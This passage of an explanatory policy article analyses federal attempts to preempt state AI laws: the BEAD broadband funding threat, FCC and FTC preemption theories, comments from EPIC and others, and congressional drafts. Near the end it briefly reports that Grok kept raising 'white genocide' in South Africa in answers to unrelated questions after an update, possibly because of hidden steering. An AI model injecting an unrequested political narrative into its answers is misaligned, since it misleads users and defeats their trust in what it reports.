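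The administration could reply that Congress made every state's share depend on NTIA's approval. But Congress also let cities and counties apply in a state's place if NTIA does not approve the state's plan in time, which suggests Congress wanted the money to reach people in the state even when the state government failed to qualify.

McGrail also sees no obvious limit to the administration's theory. Under that theory, NTIA could withhold broadband money from a state with strict cryptocurrency rules, since cryptocurrency also needs the internet. By contrast, NTIA's warning to California concerned the price of the service that BEAD subsidizes. NTIA told the state that a bill capping broadband prices for poor households could endanger its funding unless companies in BEAD were exempt, and legislators dropped the bill.

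McGrail argues that the states should win even if a judge finds the statute ambiguous, because the Supreme Court requires Congress to speak clearly in cases like this. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs "clear congressional authorization" to decide matters of "vast economic and political significance". The Court has mostly applied it to regulations, but in 2023 also used it to strike down President Joe Biden's student loan forgiveness. A second rule, which fits this case more closely, requires Congress to state conditions on federal grants "unambiguously", so that states know what they are agreeing to. The statute never mentions AI, and states had spent three years preparing BEAD plans under it before the AI condition was proposed.

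McGrail's reading is better. It also supports Butler's conclusion with better evidence, because it relies on the law Congress passed rather than a bill that failed.

### Coercion and court review

States could also argue, though weakly, that the threat is unconstitutional because it leaves them no real choice. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let Congress withhold 5 percent of certain highway funds from states with a drinking age below 21. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), it found that a threat to states' existing Medicaid money went too far, but that money made up more than 10 percent of a typical state's budget. McGrail estimates that West Virginia, one of the most exposed states, has about 2.8 percent of its $20.4 billion budget at stake, or roughly $570 million. This would be a one-time loss.

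*Dole* also requires a condition to relate to the purpose of the grant. McGrail considers this a closer question but thinks the answer will probably depend on the outcome of the dispute over the statute. A judge who accepts that AI laws affect the value of broadband networks will see a connection. Otherwise, the judge will already have ruled for the states. The order's main weakness is that Congress did not write its condition, as it had in both *Dole* and *NFIB*.

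States may struggle to get a judge to consider that weakness. Congress exempted NTIA's BEAD decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law under which people usually challenge federal agencies. A state must instead go to the federal district court in Washington, D.C., where the judge has to uphold NTIA's decision, even if it rests on a mistaken reading of the statute, unless it involved corruption, fraud or similar misconduct.

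A state could reply that a decision outside NTIA's powers is not a decision under the BEAD statute, so these limits do not apply. McGrail warns that the Supreme Court recently took a narrow view of such arguments where Congress had provided another route to court. Judges are more reluctant to assume that Congress meant to bar constitutional claims. A state might therefore do best to rely on the constitutional rule that grant conditions must be clear, which raises almost the same question as the statute.

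Blair Levin, an analyst at New Street Research, gave states that sue a "material chance" of winning but thought some might avoid a long fight to get the money sooner. Conway agreed, saying that states have usually accepted conditions they dislike but can tolerate.

### The missed deadlines

No state has had to make that choice yet. On March 6, five days before the deadline, Roth postponed the notice and said NTIA needed more time to review comments, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026). Telecompetitor's *NTIA’s Roth addresses remaining BEAD funds* reports that NTIA had received 188 written comments and heard 175 speakers. Commerce also missed the deadline for its evaluation. In Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026), published in late April, a White House official promised more progress in the coming weeks and months.

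Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told senators on April 22 that he hoped to finish the guidance on non-deployment funds within two months. In their letter, the House Democrats demanded the guidance by June 22, the end of that period. That day, Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a technology think tank, wrote for the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) that Commerce had published neither the evaluation nor the notice. Roth then promised the guidance for "this summer".

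On September 3, NTIA took a narrower step. It offered states a new round of funding for homes and businesses that the first round had missed, and left other uses to "subsequent guidance", according to Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026). StateScoop's *NTIA shares long-awaited update on use of leftover BEAD funds* reports that the Advanced Communications Law & Policy Institute at New York Law School estimated that $5.6 billion to $9.3 billion could be available for this round. That would leave roughly $12 billion to $15 billion.

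The new round also weakens the order's threat somewhat, because any money that goes into building networks falls outside the penalty.

The next day, NTIA said that more guidance was not coming right away (Neenan, 2026, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*). On September 30, a bipartisan group of six senators was still asking for it (Keith, 2026, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*). As of early December 2026, Commerce appears to have published neither the list of onerous laws nor the notice penalizing states for them, though the last clear report on the list dates from June.

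Commerce has not explained why the evaluation is late. One plausible reason is that naming particular laws and attaching a penalty to them would give states something definite to challenge. Until Commerce publishes the list, every state has to guess whether its laws would be on it.

### Lost money and abandoned bills

No state appears to have lost broadband money because of an AI law. In June the White House gave no indication that it had withheld any, according to *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press article published by ABC News. All states are still waiting for their non-deployment funds, whether or not they regulate AI. The order may have prolonged that wait, but NTIA had already withdrawn approval for non-deployment uses six months before Trump signed it.

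The threat did affect bills that had not yet passed. In the clearest case, Louisiana legislators withdrew bipartisan AI bills after several of them heard that administration officials opposed the bills and had threatened the state's BEAD money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Louisiana AI Bills Halted After Trump White House Threatens BEAD Funding* (2026). They shelved at least a third of nearly 20 proposals, and some cited the risk to funding, according to Business Report's *Louisiana pulls back on AI regulation after pressure from White House*. Others worried about slowing innovation. A handful of bills were still under consideration, including one on disclosing the use of AI.

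In Missouri, some legislators hesitated over an AI bill because the state had $900 million at stake. PYMNTS, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Nebraska State Senator Tanya Storer abandoned legislation during the White House's campaign. A White House official called its contacts with legislators routine.

States also faced pressure that did not involve money. A Utah bill died after the White House sent a memo opposing it mid-session, and a local children's advocate blamed the memo in Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026). Some Republican legislators also wanted federal rules for their own reasons, so it is hard to say how many bills the broadband threat stopped by itself, but Louisiana legislators gave it as a reason.

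There is no good evidence that a state repealed or weakened an existing law to protect its broadband money. Colorado replaced its AI Act, but its governor had wanted to change it anyway. State legislators nationwide introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025. Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored an Illinois bill to make developers of large AI models hire independent auditors, dismissed the threat by saying "we're pretty independent", and legislators there voted for the bill almost unanimously.

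Conner's warning about coercion therefore fits Louisiana better than Colorado. So far the threat has worked mainly in Republican-led states, not in the Democratic-led states whose laws Sacks complained about.

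## Whether the FCC, the FTC or Congress can override state laws

A state can keep its AI laws if it accepts the loss of its broadband money. Trump therefore also sought federal rules that would override those laws whether or not the states agreed. He asked two independent agencies, the FCC and the FTC, to work on such rules and two of his advisers to draft a proposal for Congress.

### The FCC

The national disclosure standard that Trump wants the FCC to consider would compete with laws like California's SB 53, which sets transparency rules for developers of the most advanced models.

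Butler argues that the FCC cannot impose a standard on AI companies because its authority covers only certain categories of communications providers. A company like OpenAI sends its answers over networks that other companies run, which does not make it a phone or cable company. The Supreme Court ruled against the FCC on a similar point in *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986). It refused to let the agency override state rules on how phone companies write off their equipment, because Congress had not given the agency that power.

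Butler's objection holds up well against the best reply, which relies on section 253 of the Communications Act. That section lets the FCC preempt state rules that "prohibit or have the effect of prohibiting" telecommunications services. The FCC had already raised state AI laws in a proceeding on barriers to building wireline networks. EPIC and two other groups objected there on December 18, 2025, a day after a group of state attorneys general filed comments. Section 253 might help against a state law that stopped a phone company from using AI to run its network, but it would not help against a law that makes a chatbot developer publish its safety tests. It also lets the FCC only remove state barriers, while Trump wants a new federal standard.

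The FCC has not had to defend such a standard, because its deadline to open a proceeding on one has not started to run. The order gives the chairman 90 days after Commerce identifies the onerous state laws, which Commerce appears not to have done. The chairman could start sooner, but as of early December 2026 the FCC does not appear to have opened a proceeding.

### The FTC's theory of deception

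The FTC missed its fixed deadline of March 11, 2026, by almost four months. On July 1 its commissioners, none of them Democrats, voted 2–0 to release a nine-page proposal. The Federal Register published it on July 7 as the *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), labeled it a proposed statement and listed no effective date. AI Law Wiki's *News FTC AI Policy Statement 2026* wrongly gives March 11 as the date of issue. The FTC took comments until July 31 and does not appear to have adopted a final version.

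The proposal relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their choices. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains the FTC's reasoning in *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026). AI companies have told the public, "explicitly and implicitly", that their systems try to give accurate answers that serve the user's goals, and users reasonably believe this. A company that secretly steers its system toward some other goal may therefore deceive them, and complying with a state law is no defense.

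The FTC does not object to hallucinations, the false answers that models give because of technical limits, unless a company misrepresents how often they happen. A company can also avoid liability by telling users what its system prioritizes, but the disclosure must be prominent and persistent enough to change what users expect. A line "buried in terms of service" may not be enough.

Kevin Moriarty, a privacy lawyer who advised former FTC chair Lina Khan, argues in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (2026) that the theory is both more ordinary and more aggressive than it looks. It is ordinary because it concerns what companies claim about their models, not what the models write. A company may make its chatbot as "woke" as it likes, as long as it does not suggest otherwise. The theory is aggressive because the FTC finds an implied promise of neutrality in almost any AI product.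 In its 1984 *International Harvester* decision, about tractors that sprayed hot fuel, the FTC declined to treat mere silence about a danger as deception, because that would expand the concept "virtually without limits".

The FTC says much less about preemption. It concedes that the FTC Act does not expressly preempt state law, but argues that a state law requiring a company to deceive its customers "obviously conflicts" with Section 5. Courts recognize two kinds of conflict, one of which arises when a company cannot obey both laws at once. That kind of conflict does not apply here, as Moriarty notes, because a company can do what the state requires and tell its users about it.

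The other kind is a state law that stands as an obstacle to what Congress wanted to achieve. Arnold & Porter suggest the FTC might argue that a state law could push developers to alter outputs in ways that are hard to disclose fully, which would make deception more likely. This is the FTC's best argument, but the FTC would need evidence that honest disclosure doesn't work, and its own proposal assumes that it can. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also an unlikely person to make the argument, because he called obstacle preemption "an incoherent doctrine" when he was Virginia's solicitor general.

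### EPIC's comment

EPIC asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal in *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center to the Federal Trade Commission* (2026), filed on July 31. It first argues that an agency cannot preempt state law with a policy statement. Congress has not preempted state AI laws, and the FTC cannot do so by reinterpreting Section 5.

The law strongly supports EPIC on this point. A 2026 joint comment by Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) cites a close precedent. The FCC issued a policy statement on internet freedom in 2005 and later tried to enforce its principles against Comcast, which was interfering with file-sharing. In 2010 a federal appeals court threw out the FCC's order and said that policy statements "are not delegations of regulatory authority".

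The FTC could answer that Section 5, which Congress enacted, already preempts some state laws, and that its statement only explains this. EPIC's first argument therefore does not settle the matter. A judge would still have to decide whether Section 5 conflicts with a particular state law, but would not have to defer to the FTC's opinion.

EPIC's second argument is that companies do not mislead consumers by obeying the law, including state civil rights law, because a reasonable consumer expects them to obey it. EPIC cites a July 2026 poll by the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, in which 75 percent of respondents wanted companies to prove that AI used for decisions about jobs, loans and housing does not discriminate.

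This argument is weaker than the first. People can expect a company to follow the law without knowing that the law has changed the answers they get, and a poll about what they want companies to do is weak evidence of what they think companies already do. But the FTC's evidence of what users expect is also weak. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and EFF note that it cited no survey or complaint data. The FTC did quote advertising, but the companies had promised different things. xAI called Grok a "truth-seeking AI companion for unfiltered answers", while Anthropic described Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure".

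EPIC's third argument is that algorithmic discrimination is itself an unfair practice under Section 5 of the FTC Act. Under the statute, a practice is unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. EPIC says algorithmic discrimination meets all three parts of this test because a biased system can deprive people of a job or a home, they rarely choose which system screens them, and no benefit outweighs the harm. On this view, a company that ignored state discrimination law to satisfy the FTC would violate the FTC Act.

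The FTC used its powers this way in 2023, when it accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using facial recognition to spot shoplifters without testing its accuracy. It said the resulting harm fell especially on Black, Asian, Latino and women customers. Rite Aid settled, so no court ruled on how far the unfairness test covers discrimination. The FTC could also reply that the case concerned an inaccurate system, and that its new proposal is likewise about accuracy. Cases are harder when a system makes accurate predictions with unequal results.

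### One hiring tool under both readings

Suppose an employer in Denver has 100 applicants, half of them women, and uses an AI tool to pick the 20 most likely to perform well. The tool was trained on records of past employees and gives lower scores to people with gaps in their work history. It picks 16 men and 4 women. The developer worries about liability in Colorado and removes the data on gaps. The tool then picks 12 men and 8 women.

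Under the FTC's reading, the developer may have deceived the employer, who asked for the best performers and had no reason to expect the tool to pursue any other goal. The developer could probably fix this by saying plainly that the tool ignores gaps in work history to reduce the risk of discrimination. A vaguer notice might not be enough. Arnold & Porter find it unclear whether a company could just say that its outputs comply with discrimination law.

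Under EPIC's reading, the original tool was the unfair practice. The women it rejected lost a chance at a job and could not have chosen a different tool. The last part of the unfairness test, whether benefits outweigh the harm, is harder because it depends on whether gaps in work history predict performance. If they do not, the original tool harmed women for no benefit, and the developer's change did not reduce accuracy, so the FTC also has little basis for objecting to the change. If they do, the employer can claim a real benefit from the original tool. EPIC assumes in its comment that no such benefit could outweigh the harm.

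The FTC and EPIC would disagree most when a factor is predictive but disadvantages one group. Even then, the developer can satisfy both by removing the factor and telling the employer it did so. The FTC's theory therefore gives a company a reason to write better disclosures, but little reason to ignore Colorado's law.

### Does any state law require false answers?

Butler wrote in December 2025 that no state law requires companies to alter truthful outputs. The FTC's main counterexample is Colorado law, including the act that replaced the Colorado AI Act. In its announcement, the FTC (2026) said Colorado "appears to coerce companies into altering the output of their AI models".

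The new law, SB 26-189, does not dictate what a model outputs. As Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and EFF describe it, developers must provide documentation, and companies that use AI for important decisions, such as hiring or lending, must notify the people affected. When someone sues over discrimination that state law already prohibits, the law divides fault between the developer and the company that used the AI. A developer is liable only for uses that it intended, advertised or otherwise supported.

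According to the privacy association IAPP in *A view from DC*, the FTC argues that liability for discriminatory outcomes gives companies an incentive to steer their systems' outputs. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, goes further in its comment to the FTC, saying that SB 26-189 would force companies to train models in a particular way, add caveats to their outputs or withhold some outputs.

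Colorado's law does create this incentive, and the hiring example shows how it might work. But the law doesn't require companies to deceive anyone, and federal employment law already creates much the same incentive. If such pressure amounted to forced deception, Section 5 would also conflict with federal civil rights law. Butler is right about what Colorado's law requires, and the FTC has a point only about how some companies may respond to it.

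California's 2025 law on companion chatbots is a better counterexample, though the FTC's argument centers on Colorado. The California law requires operators to have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, some of which may be true, so Butler's "no such state laws exist" is a little too absolute. But the law does little to support the FTC's case, because few users would feel deceived by a chatbot that refused to give them such information.

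### The free-speech objection

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and EFF agree with EPIC about preemption, but their main objection is that the proposal violates the First Amendment. They argue that developers make expressive choices when they select training data and decide how a model should behave, much as an editor does. They say the government may punish false claims about a product but may not decide which answers are accurate enough. They compare the proposal to an agency telling newspapers to drop their "ideological objectives" or print a prominent disclaimer. They also think the FTC takes a side, because its examples of distortion are "equity" and the correction of "historical injustices".

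They also reject the disclosure option. The government can generally require companies to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information", which might include a model's training sources or its system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives it. But a statement that a company puts ideology ahead of accuracy is neither factual nor uncontroversial. TechFreedom also calls requiring such a statement compelled speech.

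The FTC would reply that the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading advertising. That reply works if a company promised neutrality and secretly built something else, but it is much weaker if the FTC has to infer the promise from the fact that the company sells a chatbot. Moriarty also finds that inference the most doubtful part of the theory. The objection is strong, but it would not protect a company from every case the FTC might bring.

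EPIC left this free-speech argument out of its comment. It wants the FTC to use Section 5 against biased AI systems and wants states to regulate them, and a broad free-speech right for developers could hinder both. xAI has used the First Amendment against Colorado and Minnesota, and Cato uses it against SB 26-189. Public Knowledge and its allies try to limit the problem by defending state rules on factual disclosure and on how companies use AI in important decisions. A court that accepted their view of model design might still extend free-speech protection further than they do.

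America First Legal, a conservative group founded by White House adviser Stephen Miller, urged the FTC to adopt the proposal "in full", according to CyberScoop. The group said OpenAI and Anthropic had programmed their models to treat progressive values as neutral. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and EFF fear selective enforcement. They point out that the FTC took no action against xAI when Grok, after an update, kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions. If someone at xAI steered Grok to do that, this would be a clearer case of hidden steering than anything in Colorado's law.

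### Congress

EPIC accepts that Congress can preempt state AI laws. In its July comment, EPIC wrote that if the federal government wants to preempt them, "it must do so through the legislative process". It disagrees with the White House and House Republicans about what such a law should contain.

On March 20, 2026, the White House published the legislative framework that Trump had ordered. It asks Congress to preempt state laws that "act contrary to the United States' national strategy to achieve global AI dominance", but leave in place general consumer protection laws and laws that protect children. It also recommends speeding up permits for AI infrastructure, making federal data available for training, and leaving copyright disputes to the courts.

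EPIC responded the same day in *White House AI Framework Protects AI Companies, Not People* (2026), where Butler called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems". EPIC objected that it has no general privacy protections and that its proposals for children are vague. EPIC's most important criticism is that the exceptions do not mention state privacy laws or laws written specifically for AI. A state could still use an old fraud statute against an AI company, but might be unable to enforce a newer law that requires the company to test its system before it causes harm.

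The framework also fits badly with the FTC's proposal, because the framework calls for Americans to have a remedy when federal agencies try to dictate what information AI platforms provide. As Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and EFF observe, an FTC policy on acceptable outputs comes close to dictating that information.

The wording of a preemption clause can matter more than its list of exceptions. In December 2025, a House subcommittee considered 18 online safety bills, including new versions of the Kids Online Safety Act and of an update to the federal children's privacy law. Butler warned that these two bills would block any state law that "relates to" their provisions. Almost every rule for technology companies relates to how they handle data or design products, so Butler expected courts to strike down many kinds of state privacy and safety laws.

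Past cases support this concern. The Supreme Court read the same words broadly in *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992) and stopped states from using their consumer protection laws against misleading airfare advertisements. Three years later, in a case about employee health plans, the Court warned that the phrase has no natural limit and looked to the purpose of the federal law instead. Butler's claim that such bills would nullify "all" state laws on privacy and children's online safety is therefore too strong. But companies would have a new defense against many of those laws, and states could spend years in court learning which ones survive.

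A draft from June 2026 takes a narrower approach. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a three-year bar on state laws about AI development, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft would also write existing federal AI programs into law, as Kelley (2026) reports in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. One safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

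The draft is a serious compromise compared with Cruz's ten-year moratorium, because it is shorter, has a Democratic sponsor and includes at least some federal policy. It would clearly override California's SB 53, which regulates the companies that develop the most advanced models. Minnesota's ban on nudification tools might survive, because it has more to do with how people use AI. Colorado's new law would be harder to classify, since it imposes duties on both developers and the companies that use their systems. The draft would still conflict with EPIC's preference for a federal floor, because states could not set stricter rules for development while the bar lasted.

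In September, *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) found that legislators were more willing to regulate AI but that there was no quick path to a law. Later that month, *'Dumbfounds us all'* (News From The States, 2026) reported that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the November midterms was a fairly weak one on electricity costs.

Democrats did well in those elections. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard. As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law that broadly preempts state AI laws.
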